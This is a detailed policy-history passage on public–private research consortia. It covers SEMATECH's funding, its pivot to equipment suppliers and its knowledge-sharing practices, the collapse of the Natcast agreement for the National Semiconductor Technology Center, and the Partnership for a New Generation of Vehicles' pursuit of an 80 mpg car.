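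The date of DARPA's ultimatum comes from *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller 2011), a doctoral dissertation that used documents and interviews to examine what the government got for its money. It concludes that the government received no tangible return. The department might have expected progress on advanced lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, and on chips designed for one specific use, which weapons often need in small numbers. DARPA repeatedly raised its research priorities but could not get SEMATECH to concentrate on them. Benzmiller blames the way SEMATECH was set up and funded, which left the government without the power to set the consortium's direction, but also credits DARPA with contributions that SEMATECH needed for its commercial success.

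This is a narrow definition of a return. For a department worried about relying on foreign chips, any part SEMATECH played in the industry's recovery was also a return. CSIS also notes that the consortium widened its programme to include flexible manufacturing of single-purpose chips, so it did not entirely ignore the military's interests.

CSIS takes the opposite view of the department's limited role, arguing that fixed targets set years ahead would very likely have broken up the consortium because the industry was changing too fast. Both assessments may be correct. The companies had good reason to stay because the consortium worked on their problems, but that focus also meant it did little work on DARPA's.

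In another section of the law (available on GovInfo), Congress told the advisory council to consider loans and loan guarantees as well as grants, and to look at whether the government could recover what it spent.

### The end of the subsidy

SEMATECH's federal funding was never entirely safe. According to Benzmiller's timeline, defence cuts in 1990 put its renewal in doubt. William Spencer, who ran the consortium from 1990 to 1997, later called stable funding one of the conditions of its success. The National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* reports his view that it was critical for the President's budget to include SEMATECH every year, because this kept it out of spending fights inside the agencies.

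In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on the subsidy by fiscal year 1997, which began in October 1996. Moore described this as the members' own decision. Irwin and Klenow add a complication. They cite reports of an unwritten understanding, dating from 1987, that federal money would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded. If those reports are right, the members gave up little more than they were about to lose. (CSIS dates the end of government support to 1993, but Congress passed a renewal that year.)

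Without the match, members could have kept a $200 million budget only by doubling their dues. A firm with $1 billion in sales would have paid $20 million instead of $10 million. SEMATECH shrank instead, and CSIS reports that admitting foreign companies only partly made up for the loss. Members kept paying, which suggests they valued the work. They would be expected to fund less research once a dollar of it cost them a dollar instead of about fifty cents, so the cuts do not show that the abandoned work was worthless. Some of it may have been worth doing for the industry as a whole, as in the wafer example.

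New York State later funded the consortium and got a more tangible return than the Defense Department had, because the headquarters moved to Albany.

CSIS considers SEMATECH's loss of federal money a long-term weakness and contrasts it with Imec, a chip research centre in Belgium that opened in 1984 with full government funding. Forty years later, Imec still got about a quarter of its much larger budget from public sources.

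### A successor without matching funds

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for chip research and told the Commerce Department to establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Like SEMATECH, it was to be a consortium of companies and government agencies, but with a broader mission that included building prototypes, training workers and investing in start-ups.

Unlike SEMATECH, the center had no chip companies among its founding members, which Natcast lists as the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the National Science Foundation, and Natcast itself, the non-profit corporation that ran the center. Companies and universities joined later, and about 200 had registered before the end, but nearly all of Natcast's money was federal.

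Its planners expected that to change. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the center follow Imec's path. Federal money would pay for central laboratories in the first five years, members' fees would cover more of the joint research in the next five, and work for individual companies would come after that. CSIS had already warned that expecting the center to support itself after five years was a potentially fatal weakness.

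On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, Commerce signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast. The award was worth up to $6.3 billion, in addition to $1.1 billion for work on chip packaging, according to *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that handles this research money. The agreement required Commerce to pay in advance, every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and omitted the standard clause that lets the government end a contract whenever it chooses.

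In *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, Clare Zhang (2025) quotes a former member of the center's advisory committee as saying that Natcast's independence was meant partly to shield it from "the vagaries of annual government funding". Spencer, by contrast, had wanted SEMATECH in the President's budget each year.

### The collapse of Natcast

The agreement lasted seven months. People who had worked on the center told Zhang that the new administration had not approved plans, which delayed research awards and laboratories from the start. On 25 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the agreement was void and the department would not honour it. Lutnick objected to the advance payments and the limits on termination, which he saw as an attempt to bind later administrations. He also accused the previous administration of filling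 Natcast with its own former officials. The Department of Commerce announced that NIST would run the center instead.

The legal argument rested on the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars agencies from creating a corporation to act on their behalf unless a law specifically allows it. The Department of Justice (2025) concluded in an opinion dated 2 September that Commerce had exercised undue control over the private citizens who incorporated Natcast. Zhang reports that the department had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan was lawful. The department now called that advice flawed.

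Natcast dismissed its staff and closed in September. *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid but lost $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning. Natcast's partners lost their awards too. The largest award was $825 million for a lithography centre at the Albany research complex, which New York had committed $1 billion to expand.

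SEMATECH would have been much harder to attack on these grounds, because its member companies had incorporated it themselves and Congress named it in the law that authorised its grants. But a consortium can lose its funding even when its legal basis is sound. In December 2025 Commerce also ended a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the chipmakers' university research programme, for an institute working on computer models of chip production. Commerce used its ordinary right to cancel, without alleging any illegality, and officials told GAO that the project did not fit the administration's priorities. The institute, which had more than 100 members, stopped work in February 2026, and the corporation laid off over two-thirds of its employees.

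Commerce thus ended both awards within a year, although one agreement restricted cancellation and the other allowed it freely. A consortium's sources of income seem to matter more than the wording of its contract. SEMATECH survived the end of its subsidy because its members already paid half its costs, while Natcast had almost no other income. The comparison is a little unfair to Natcast, since SEMATECH's members had more than two years' warning and eight years to see what they were getting. If the Defense Department had pulled out in 1989, SEMATECH might have closed as well.

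A year after the cancellation, the center had barely begun operating. Commerce issued a new charter in April 2026 under which it would run the center itself, but in May its officials told GAO that they had not yet contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the charter lists as members. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to its recommendation to write one. By mid-July, Commerce had spent about 5% of the $11 billion, mostly on NIST's own research.

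Commerce has meanwhile offered money from the research programme to individual companies. It made three awards worth $900 million in return for shares. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists another $874 million in planned funding, again for minority stakes, and Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports a further round for four firms in October. Shares give taxpayers the kind of tangible return that Benzmiller found missing at SEMATECH. As a shareholder, however, the government gains when a company keeps its discoveries to itself, whereas a consortium is supposed to spread them.

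A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had put years into the center "only to have it go away", and predicted that many would not engage with a replacement. Firms are still willing to take federal money individually, but joint research requires more of them. They must lend engineers and share knowledge for years before they see much benefit, and they lose that investment if the government withdraws its support.

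## What SEMATECH's members worked on and shared

SEMATECH's members paid dues and contributed good engineers and technical knowledge, but they guarded their best knowledge of how to make chips. Within two years, the consortium had largely given up on developing complete manufacturing processes and concentrated instead on the machines its members bought from outside suppliers. Cooperation thus shifted from horizontal (among firms that sell the same product) to vertical (between those firms and their suppliers).

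### The factory in Austin

Executives from several member companies and suppliers drew up the first research plan in 1987. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), they intended to spend more than 80% of the budget inside the consortium, building and using a chip factory. Engineers there would demonstrate the manufacture of chips with circuit lines 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) wide, then 0.5 and finally 0.35. Narrower lines allow more components on each chip. Members would take what they learned back to their own plants.

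Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and manufacturers often find the right settings by experiment, so a complete, working process is valuable and hard to reproduce. Because SEMATECH was short of time, it borrowed two such processes. AT&T supplied one for a 64-kilobit static memory chip, along with temporary staff and partly finished wafers, and IBM supplied one for a 4-megabit DRAM. The Austin factory completed its first static memory chips on 27 March 1989, three days early.

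The other members could make little use of this success. AT&T considered the process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the data showing how the steps fitted together. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) reports that the chief operating officer therefore thought members would gain nothing from more work on the yield, the share of chips that work. SEMATECH also cut back the IBM project, making only the later layers of the chip. One of its directors explained that it lacked the resources for the whole plan and that some of the tasks would not have helped the members.

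In May 1989, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard to design new test chips for the next phase and planned to give every member the full process data, which would have avoided the dispute over ownership. But that same month, the consortium reorganised itself around individual machines.

### Why the work moved to suppliers

Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, attribute the change mainly to chipmakers' reluctance to share the process technology they relied on to compete with one another. GAO instead emphasises an internal SEMATECH study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a level of sales that threatened the suppliers' survival.

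Gordon Moore further explained in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that the members had never agreed on what they wanted from the factory. Some expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The members also found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a plant at full volume.

All these explanations are probably right. The suppliers' troubles made work on equipment urgent, but they do not explain why the process work had been disappointing. AT&T's restrictions show that secrecy was an obstacle. But even if members had shared everything, a demonstration line could not have reproduced the problems of a full-volume factory. SEMATECH's managers also said that making wafers from start to finish duplicated what members already did in-house.

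SEMATECH's budget shifted quickly toward projects with equipment makers. These took about $130 million of its $233 million in 1991, or 56%, compared with less than $30 million two years earlier, according to figures Irwin and Klenow cite. Spending on equipment for the consortium's own production lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. GAO gives a lower figure for outside research, about 48% of the 1991 budget, perhaps because some of the work with equipment makers took place in Austin. Both figures are far above the 20% that DARPA had asked for in 1988.

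The first plan left SEMATECH with an expensive factory. SEMATECH spent $990 million from 1988 to 1992, 37% of it on outside research and 35% on building and running its facilities, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). By 1992 the factory was using only about 60% of its capacity. GAO thought that a proper study of the suppliers at the outset might have led to a cheaper factory for testing individual machines. SEMATECH also dropped its work on testing, assembling and packaging finished chips. Three founding members that disliked the new direction had left by early 1993.

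In *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (1994), Grindley, Mowery and Silverman judged the new goals more modest than the old ones but credited them with significant tangible results.

### How the equipment projects worked

SEMATECH paid suppliers to improve their existing machines or develop new ones, often splitting the cost with them. Most suppliers were too small to build a clean room, the dust-free space that chipmaking requires, so SEMATECH set aside part of its own. Suppliers could run their machines there under factory conditions, with help from the consortium's engineers. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, worked on making the machines more reliable.

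By April 1992, SEMATECH had announced 30 contracts to develop new equipment and 13 to improve existing equipment. Much of the money went to a few firms. Lithography alone took $145 million over five years, mainly for work with two suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. In 1991, executives from member companies told GAO they were unsure whether either supplier would sell enough machines to become competitive.

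Suppliers also worried that their designs would leak to competitors if they worked in a shared building. Ham and colleagues report that most equipment projects therefore moved to the suppliers' own sites, and that suppliers generally kept the intellectual property. This was easier to arrange than sharing among chipmakers, because an equipment project usually needed only one supplier, while a common manufacturing process needed knowledge from several competing members.

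The consortium also developed common ways to judge equipment. These included a standard test of whether a machine performed as its maker promised, which saved each member from running its own, and a model of the cost of owning a machine, not just buying it. Suppose one machine costs $1 million and works 60% of the time, while another costs $1.2 million and works 90% of the time. To get the equivalent of one machine running constantly, a factory would spend $1.67 million on the cheaper machine but only $1.33 million on the more expensive one. A supplier that knows its customers will make this calculation has a reason to invest in reliability.

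### Standards and the roadmap

SEMATECH's members had most of the country's chipmaking capacity, so suppliers took notice when the members agreed on a standard. With common standards, suppliers had to adapt their machines less for each customer. One member told GAO that the industry would not have adopted these standards if the companies had kept acting alone. However, three members were dissatisfied with the early work on standards for linking factory machines to computers.

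The members also agreed on technology roadmaps, which were schedules of when they would need new equipment and what it would have to do. *Between Promise and Performance* (Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner, 2019) describes a "Black Book" in which SEMATECH set dates for each reduction in the width of circuit lines. The Semiconductor Industry Association later produced roadmaps for the industry, and Moore said SEMATECH took a leading part in pursuing them.

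A roadmap helps because suppliers must start designing a machine years before anyone buys it. If 14 customers want different machines at different times, the supplier has to guess which to build. A common schedule gives it one target. Chipmakers can agree that they will all need a 0.35-micron machine by a certain year without revealing which chips they will make with it.

The clearest example came later, when the industry prepared to move from silicon wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre ones. Intel had led one earlier change of wafer size and IBM the next. Both had subsidised suppliers and guaranteed orders, and both told Ham and colleagues that the costs outweighed the advantage of going first. Other chipmakers then bought the new machines without bearing those costs, which is the spillover problem. The move to 300 millimetres looked likely to cost suppliers over $10 billion,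 about ten times as much as the previous change, and no company was willing to lead it alone.

Thirteen chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan took part in the International 300mm Initiative, a subsidiary that SEMATECH set up in 1995. Suppliers had made ten different carrier systems for moving 200-millimetre wafers around a factory. The initiative and its Japanese counterpart, Selete, agreed to accept only two for 300-millimetre wafers. The initiative tested suppliers' machines but, unlike SEMATECH, did not pay to develop them.

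Some suppliers invested in 300-millimetre equipment before the chipmakers were ready to buy it, and complained that the consortium had pushed them to start too early. With a roadmap, suppliers don't each have to guess when to invest. But if its dates are wrong, they all make the same mistake, and the chipmakers who set the dates do not bear most of the cost.

### Engineers on loan

Assignees were employees of member companies who worked at SEMATECH for a fixed period and then returned to their companies. Irwin and Klenow report that about 220 of the consortium's 400 technical staff were assignees, who stayed for 6 to 30 months. GAO counted 212 assignees among the 336 technical and managerial staff in the operating divisions in March 1991. Permanent employees usually worked in law, finance and public relations, where there was little technical knowledge to take back to a member company.

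SEMATECH looked for engineers with five to ten years of relevant experience who ranked in the top 10% to 15% of their field. One company screened seven volunteers for each one it sent to Austin for an interview. SEMATECH reimbursed members for their assignees' salaries, so the main sacrifice was losing a good engineer for two years. To make that easier to accept, SEMATECH promised not to hire an assignee permanently unless the employer agreed.

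In September 1989, each company had between 3 and 27 assignees, roughly in line with its dues. The largest contributors therefore had the most people learning from the work, even if every member received the same research whatever it paid.

Members could also learn through visits, reports, workshops and 14 technical advisory boards, which typically met four times a year. In November 1988 more than 200 people from the member companies and the Defense Department attended a three-day workshop on how SEMATECH had built its factory. They received the blueprints, and later an 11-hour video and written answers to 194 questions. Six members planned to copy the design when building or upgrading their own plants.

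GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) reports which method of technology transfer executives from seven member companies thought worked best. Five chose personal contact through assignees, one chose workshops and seminars, and one chose written reports. This fits what is known about chipmaking, where much of the skill lies in details that engineers find hard to write down.

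GAO also interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who had returned to their companies over about a year. Fourteen rated the experience as valuable or very valuable, and 13 said the same of its effect on their careers. This group did not include people who had left their employers. Eight of the first 41 assignees to leave SEMATECH had retired or resigned from their member companies, which therefore lost whatever those assignees had learned.

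### What members found useful

All seven executives in the 1991 interviews said SEMATECH's research had improved their companies' operations. Four had adopted its methods for evaluating and improving equipment, two had used its factory designs, and two had used its techniques for controlling defects. One company owned nearly all the machines in the improvement programme, so it benefited from almost every upgrade. Smaller items also helped, such as a way of adding ozone to a factory's water supply to control bacteria.

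In 1992 GAO asked all 14 original members whether they had got their money's worth:

| Answer | Members |
|---|---|
| Broke even or did better overall | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
| Broke even or gained for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Received less than expected | Harris, LSI Logic |
| Gave examples but no overall judgement | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |
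| Did not respond | Micron |

Harris and LSI Logic had preferred SEMATECH's original plan to improve yields and cut costs through better manufacturing methods. NCR, one of the satisfied companies, said it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH. Members as a group particularly valued closer relations with suppliers and the common methods for judging equipment.

These answers are better evidence of what members used than of how much it was worth. The executives interviewed in 1991 sat on the board that supervised SEMATECH's technical work. When the companies replied in 1992, the government was deciding whether to keep paying half of SEMATECH's costs, so they had a reason to speak well of it. This makes the complaints from Harris and LSI Logic more persuasive, although both firms were leaving or about to leave.

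### Exclusive rights

At first, an equipment maker that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH also licensed its own knowledge exclusively to members for two years, after which other American firms could use it for a nominal royalty. Both rules discouraged chipmakers from staying out and free-riding.

The one-year bar on outside sales was hard on suppliers because it left them fewer sales from which to recover development costs. For example, a machine might cost $42 million to develop and sell for three years before something better replaces it. If members bought 20 a year and other chipmakers bought 40, the supplier would sell 180 machines and need to recover about $233,000 of the development cost on each. Losing a year of outside sales would reduce the total to 140 machines and raise that figure to $300,000. If outsiders bought a competitor's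 machine in that first year and stayed with it, only 60 sales would remain, and the supplier would need to recover $700,000 on each. Members would then have the machine to themselves, but it would be more expensive and its supplier would be weaker.

SEMATECH dropped its one-year bar in late 1991. Non-members and equipment makers had criticised it fiercely, and the consortium was by then spending about half its budget to strengthen suppliers, so it made little sense to keep them out of Japan, their most important foreign market, for a year. Japan bought 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, and many American suppliers already had sales offices there.

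SEMATECH also ended the two-year exclusive licence. The licence probably mattered less by then, because suppliers owned most of what the equipment projects produced and wanted to sell it as widely as possible.

Members kept a right of first acceptance, which let them order and receive new equipment before anyone else. Irwin and Klenow put the resulting lead at six to nine months. This arrangement cost suppliers much less than the earlier ban on sales to nonmembers, because once a machine was ready for market they could sell it to anyone, including members' Japanese competitors, as long as they served members first.

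The change let firms that had not paid benefit more, so companies had less reason to join. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that tracks the industry, warned GAO that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem unless it offered its members some specific advantage. Yet most members stayed after exclusivity ended, so a head start of a few months and what their assignees learned seem to have been enough for them.

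### What "pre-competitive" came to mean

By 1992 members were sharing test methods, cost models, factory designs, equipment standards and their experience of which approaches had failed, but not chip designs or their best complete processes. Whether research was basic or applied had little to do with whether members shared it. Most of SEMATECH's work was very practical, and its officials objected to a 1992 DARPA funding proposal partly because they feared it would replace research usable in two or three years with research that would take ten.

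Members seem to have shared freely when no single company could have kept the advantage to itself. A supplier wants to sell an improved machine to every chipmaker, so a member gave up little by helping to improve it. But a company could keep secret how it adjusted a hundred manufacturing steps to work together. The factory blueprints were easy to share because the members' engineers had planned the building together and no company had owned the design beforehand.

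In practice, then, research was pre-competitive if a company could not have kept much of the benefit to itself anyway, or if the members had created it together from the start. Stronger members therefore did not share their working manufacturing processes, the knowledge that might have helped a struggling member most.

Members did share valuable technology with competitors outside SEMATECH. In 1992 IBM agreed to develop a new memory chip with Toshiba and Siemens, and Advanced Micro Devices agreed to develop and make flash memory with Fujitsu. Texas Instruments was already working with Hitachi. In such a contract, a company chooses its partner and bargains for something in return. At SEMATECH, a member would have given its manufacturing process to 13 other companies at once, some of which had little to offer in exchange.

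### Alliances outside the consortium

Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues (2019), in *Government as Network Catalyst*, studied alliances of this kind among 451 organisations in the chip industry from 1987 to 1999. They counted joint development, licensing, joint ventures and several other arrangements. Their estimates for 1987 to 1990 imply that the odds of an alliance were roughly three times as high between a SEMATECH member and a non-member as between two otherwise similar non-members. Members also formed more alliances than comparable firms from 1991 to 1993, but there was no clear difference after that. (The article describes a decline for 1995 to 1997 as significant, although its p-value of 0.066 misses the usual threshold of 0.05.)

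Beyond this general tendency to form alliances, members were not significantly more likely to choose each other as partners in the early years, and from 1995 to 1997 they were less likely to do so. SEMATECH does not appear to have made its members close partners outside its own programme.

Firm size may also explain a good deal of the early result. SEMATECH's members included most of the country's largest chipmakers, which other firms would have wanted as partners anyway, and the model for 1987 to 1990 does not adjust for firm size.

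*Between Promise and Performance* uses similar data to test whether being well connected helped firms technically. It measures connection by eigenvector centrality, which is higher for firms whose partners are well connected, and leaves out ties that existed only through SEMATECH. From 1992 to 1995, members scored 0.216 higher than comparable firms on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average was 0.167. Members could also make chips with finer circuit lines, as could better-connected firms in general. Whetsell and colleagues suggest that SEMATECH improved its members' technology partly by improving their connections.

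Their stricter analysis, which compared each firm with itself from 1992 to 1999, gives this explanation less support. The gain in connection fell to 0.085. Members still had a technical advantage of 9.9 points on a scale of roughly 100, and accounting for their connections reduced it only to 9.7. This comparison also depends entirely on firms that joined or left during those years, many of them foreign companies that joined in 1996, so it reveals little about the founders that stayed throughout.

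Neither study separates equipment suppliers from chipmakers, so neither can show whether ties between the two grew stronger. In June 1990, SEMATECH's members adopted guidelines for sharing their plans with important suppliers and telling those suppliers how their machines performed over long periods in the factory. When GAO surveyed suppliers two years later, 23 of 26 supplier executives said that relations with members had improved, and 20 expected further improvement. An executive at one chipmaker said that suppliers used to deny that their machines had problems but now worked with customers to fix them. However, the surveyed suppliers all belonged to SEMATECH's own suppliers' association, and GAO had dropped five companies from its earlier sample, including one that had gone out of business.

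## A shared product target: the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles

On 29 September 1993, President Clinton and the chief executives of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles (PNGV), in which the companies and the federal government agreed to work towards a car. The three companies competed to sell cars, whereas SEMATECH's members cooperated mostly on machines that none of them sold. The PNGV partners shared a specification and a set of deadlines, but had no common laboratory.

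### The target

The partners wanted a family car with up to three times the fuel economy of a 1994 Chrysler Concorde, Ford Taurus or Chevrolet Lumina. Those models averaged 26.6 miles per gallon (mpg), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003), so the target was about 80 mpg. GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000) lists the other requirements. The car had to carry up to six people, reach 60 miles per hour in 12 seconds, travel 380 miles without refuelling and meet safety and emission rules. It also had to cost no more to buy and run than an ordinary car.

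Spillovers were only part of the reason for public funding. Fuel was cheap in the United States, and most of the benefit of burning less of it, such as lower oil imports and carbon dioxide emissions, would go to people other than the car's buyer. So even a company that could keep its discoveries secret would have earned little from them. The partners hoped to avoid this problem by making the car as cheap and roomy as any other, so that customers would have no reason to refuse the better mileage.

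They also wanted to improve American car manufacturing and to put useful innovations into ordinary models as soon as they were ready. Neither goal had a numerical target, and most of the public argument was about the 80 mpg goal.

The partners planned to choose their technologies in 1997, show concept cars in 2000 and build production prototypes by 2004. A concept car shows that the technologies work together but need not be affordable. A production prototype is a car that a company could manufacture economically within three to five years, though the plan did not require the companies to sell such a car.

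### Who ran it

The three carmakers had already formed an organisation for joint research, the United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR), in 1992. The Commerce Department led the federal side. Eight technical teams recommended research on subjects such as batteries and materials, and company engineers chaired all but the fuel-cell team. Each federal agency still decided for itself what to fund.

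The National Research Council reviewed the programme almost every year. After its first review, in 1994, it recommended a strong federal manager, a single budget for the most important work and one USCAR team to develop the car, but none of these changes was made. In its second review, the council described the federal side as "a loose assembly of individual projects", some of them older than PNGV, over which the programme's manager had very little influence.

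The companies also decided early to build three separate cars. The National Research Council later agreed that a joint car would have been impractical. Building separate cars limited cooperation to research on components, and each company kept its work on combining them to itself.

### What counted as a match

In their founding declaration, *Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (1993), the partners expected "significant cost sharing", with a larger federal share for riskier projects, but stated that they were not committing any specific sum. Reviewers generally took the plan to be an equal split between government and industry.

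A launch statement compared the results PNGV would need with those of the Apollo and Manhattan projects, but Congress never gave the programme its own budget. The administration added up research that five agencies were already funding. GAO estimated this research at $1.25 billion from fiscal year 1995 to 1999, or about $250 million a year. The Energy Department provided half.

GAO thought this total too high, because 45% of the money went to research that was only indirectly relevant or that PNGV's teams did not coordinate. The National Science Foundation, for example, had judged the relevance of a sample of grants from one year and applied the result to all its grants in every year. The carmakers told GAO they had trouble finding out what much of the foundation's and the Commerce Department's research was about. They also complained that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often ignored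 their advice on its research. Without the loosely related work, the federal contribution was about $138 million a year.

The companies' contribution was even harder to establish. They reported spending about $980 million in 1999 on research related to PNGV's goals, out of $18 billion in total research and development spending. USCAR collected the figures confidentially, and most of the money went to private projects that the reviewers could not inspect. The firmest figure is the roughly $130 million that industry contributed to Energy Department projects over three years.

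The industry's share of the cost therefore depends on what one counts. The second and third rows below are yearly averages for fiscal years 1997 to 1999, calculated from GAO's figures.

| What counts | Government | Industry | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal research listed under PNGV and all related company research, 1999 | $254 million | $980 million | 79% |
| All Energy Department research for PNGV and industry's recorded contributions to it | $126 million | $43 million | 26% |
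| Only the Energy Department projects whose cost industry shared | $58 million | $43 million | 43% |

The two sides split the funding for their joint projects close to equally. The $980 million shows that the companies took the technology seriously, but matching funds are supposed to support research that would not otherwise happen, and nobody outside the companies could tell how much of this spending was due to PNGV.

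In 1994, the National Research Council warned that research close to the market would become highly proprietary, so the government would have to rely on "good faith" accounting. By its third review, *Outstanding Program Issues* (1997), the council had repeatedly asked PNGV for spending figures and had still not received them.

Critics on both left and right called the programme corporate welfare. *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles Is Corporate Welfare*, a Common Dreams opinion article from 2000, described it as one of the most unnecessary corporate giveaways of recent times. In June 2000 the House of Representatives voted to end its funding, but the final spending bill restored it.

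The carmakers received little federal cash, so this complaint was weak on that point. GAO's list of Energy Department contracts shows about $39 million going to the three carmakers over three years, less than 0.1% of what they spent on research and development. Most of the federal money in the later years went to national laboratories, suppliers and other contractors. But the carmakers strongly influenced how others spent it. Until mid-1996, for instance, government money for fuel-cell research at Los Alamos National Laboratory passed through a General Motors contract.

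The sums were also too small to change the companies' plans much. The companies told the National Research Council in 2000 that they lacked talented people and new ideas more than money. They valued the federal laboratories for their knowledge of basic science and for equipment that the companies could not justify buying, such as the neutron source at Oak Ridge, which researchers used to examine the atomic structure of materials.

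### Why the companies chose diesel

PNGV's researchers began by working out where a car's energy went. In city driving, the engine wasted 62% of the energy in the fuel and idling took another 17%. Only about 13% reached the wheels. The researchers concluded that the car had to be much lighter and its engine much more efficient.

A hybrid car has an electric motor and a battery as well as an engine. The engine can be smaller and can switch off when the car stops, and the motor recovers some of the energy that braking would otherwise waste. In 1997 PNGV chose hybrids with small diesel engines, which use less fuel than gasoline engines. It dropped other options, including gas turbines and flywheels. It kept fuel cells as a longer-term project; these make electricity from hydrogen without burning it.

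The deadlines heavily influenced this choice. Before the selection, the National Research Council had predicted that the most unconventional technologies would not be ready and that PNGV would end up mostly with improved versions of existing engines. PNGV was supposed to produce a breakthrough, but requiring an affordable car within ten years favoured technology that companies already understood. The result resembles Mowery's finding that industry-led consortia tend to choose short-term work.

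### The concept cars

All three companies showed their cars on schedule, between December 1999 and February 2000.

| | DaimlerChrysler ESX3 | Ford Prodigy | General Motors Precept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mileage | 72 mpg | 70 mpg | 80 mpg |
| Diesel engine | 1.5 litres | 1.2 litres | 1.3 litres |
| Battery | Lithium-ion | Nickel-metal hydride | Nickel-metal hydride, later lithium polymer |
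| Body | Moulded plastic panels with aluminium tubing | Mainly aluminium | Mainly aluminium |

Chrysler had merged with Germany's Daimler-Benz in 1998. The mileages are the companies' own projections, converted to gasoline equivalents, and nobody had yet run tests to confirm them.

None of the cars met the cost requirement. General Motors reached 80 mpg on paper, but with materials that were too expensive for production. DaimlerChrysler gave up some mileage to save money but still expected the ESX3 to cost $7,500 more than a comparable ordinary car, down from a $15,000 premium for its previous concept car. Industry representatives told GAO that they did not expect to sell such a car at a competitive price in the near future. Customers were buying larger vehicles, and cheap fuel gave them little reason to change.

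### The clash with emission limits

At the end of 1999, just as the concept cars were appearing, EPA announced new "Tier 2" limits on nitrogen oxides and soot. Diesel engines produce a lot of both, and the usual ways of reducing one can increase the other. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine, for example, lowers nitrogen oxides but can produce more soot. In 2001, the National Research Council reported estimates that treating the exhaust afterwards would increase fuel use by 0.5% to 8%. Sulphur in the fuel could also ruin some of the treatment equipment.

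Without diesel, PNGV's cars could have lost as much as 25% of their fuel economy, which would have taken the Precept from 80 mpg to 60. The government was asking for a car that used very little fuel while tightening the rules on the engine most likely to achieve it. Both aims were reasonable, and somebody had to decide between them. EPA was a member of PNGV, and senior officials and company executives sat together on PNGV's steering group. Yet the National Research Council raised the question in 2000 and knew of no substantive discussion that followed.

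Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, puts more of the blame on the original specification. He pointed out in Access Magazine in 2001 that the emission standard PNGV used for its 1997 choice was weaker than one California had already adopted. With a stricter standard, the companies might never have chosen diesel. The National Research Council had warned before the selection that tighter EPA limits could rule diesel out. The companies could not have known exactly what EPA would do, but they had good reason to expect stricter limits.

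### FreedomCAR

In *Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2001), its seventh review of the program, the National Research Council commented on PNGV's goals for the first time. It thought PNGV could not achieve both 80 mpg and affordability by 2004, and that no reasonable amount of money would have changed this. The batteries in Japanese hybrids, for example, cost at least five times PNGV's target.

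The family car was also becoming a less important target, because vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles now made up 46% of sales. A truck that gets 15 mpg burns 1,000 gallons over 15,000 miles, so cutting its fuel use by 20% saves 200 gallons. The same percentage cut in a 30 mpg car saves only 100.

On 9 January 2002, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that FreedomCAR would replace PNGV. It kept the three carmakers and much the same management, but the Energy Department took over from Commerce, and most of the attention moved to hydrogen fuel cells. The partners abandoned the 2004 prototypes and set targets for components instead.

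In *Updating Automotive Research* (2002), Sperling approved of the change but thought it overdue. He quoted the National Research Council's conclusion that production prototypes did not belong in a pre-competitive programme, because their timing and construction were too closely tied to each company's core business. This was a basic difficulty with a product target, since the companies had more reason to keep their work to themselves as it got closer to the target. Fuel cells' share of the Energy Department's PNGV money had already grown from about 15% in the mid-1990s to about 30% in 2001, partly because the companies were no longer willing to share what they knew about hybrids.

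Ford and DaimlerChrysler together invested over $1 billion in Ballard, a Canadian fuel-cell company, and General Motors worked on fuel cells with Toyota. Like SEMATECH's members, the carmakers put some of their most valuable technology into alliances with partners they chose themselves.

### Toyota and Honda

By the time PNGV was replaced, drivers could already buy a hybrid from a company outside it. Toyota approved its hybrid project on 30 June 1995 and announced that December that the car would go on sale in two years. The first prototypes would not start, and engineers needed more than a month to get one moving, according to Fortune's *The Birth of the Prius* (2006). The Prius went on sale in Japan on 10 December 1997, about when PNGV was choosing its technologies. Honda's two-seat Insight became the first hybrid on the American market, and the Prius followed in August 2000 at $19,995.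 Toyota sold 15,556 Priuses in the United States in 2001, according to Just Auto.

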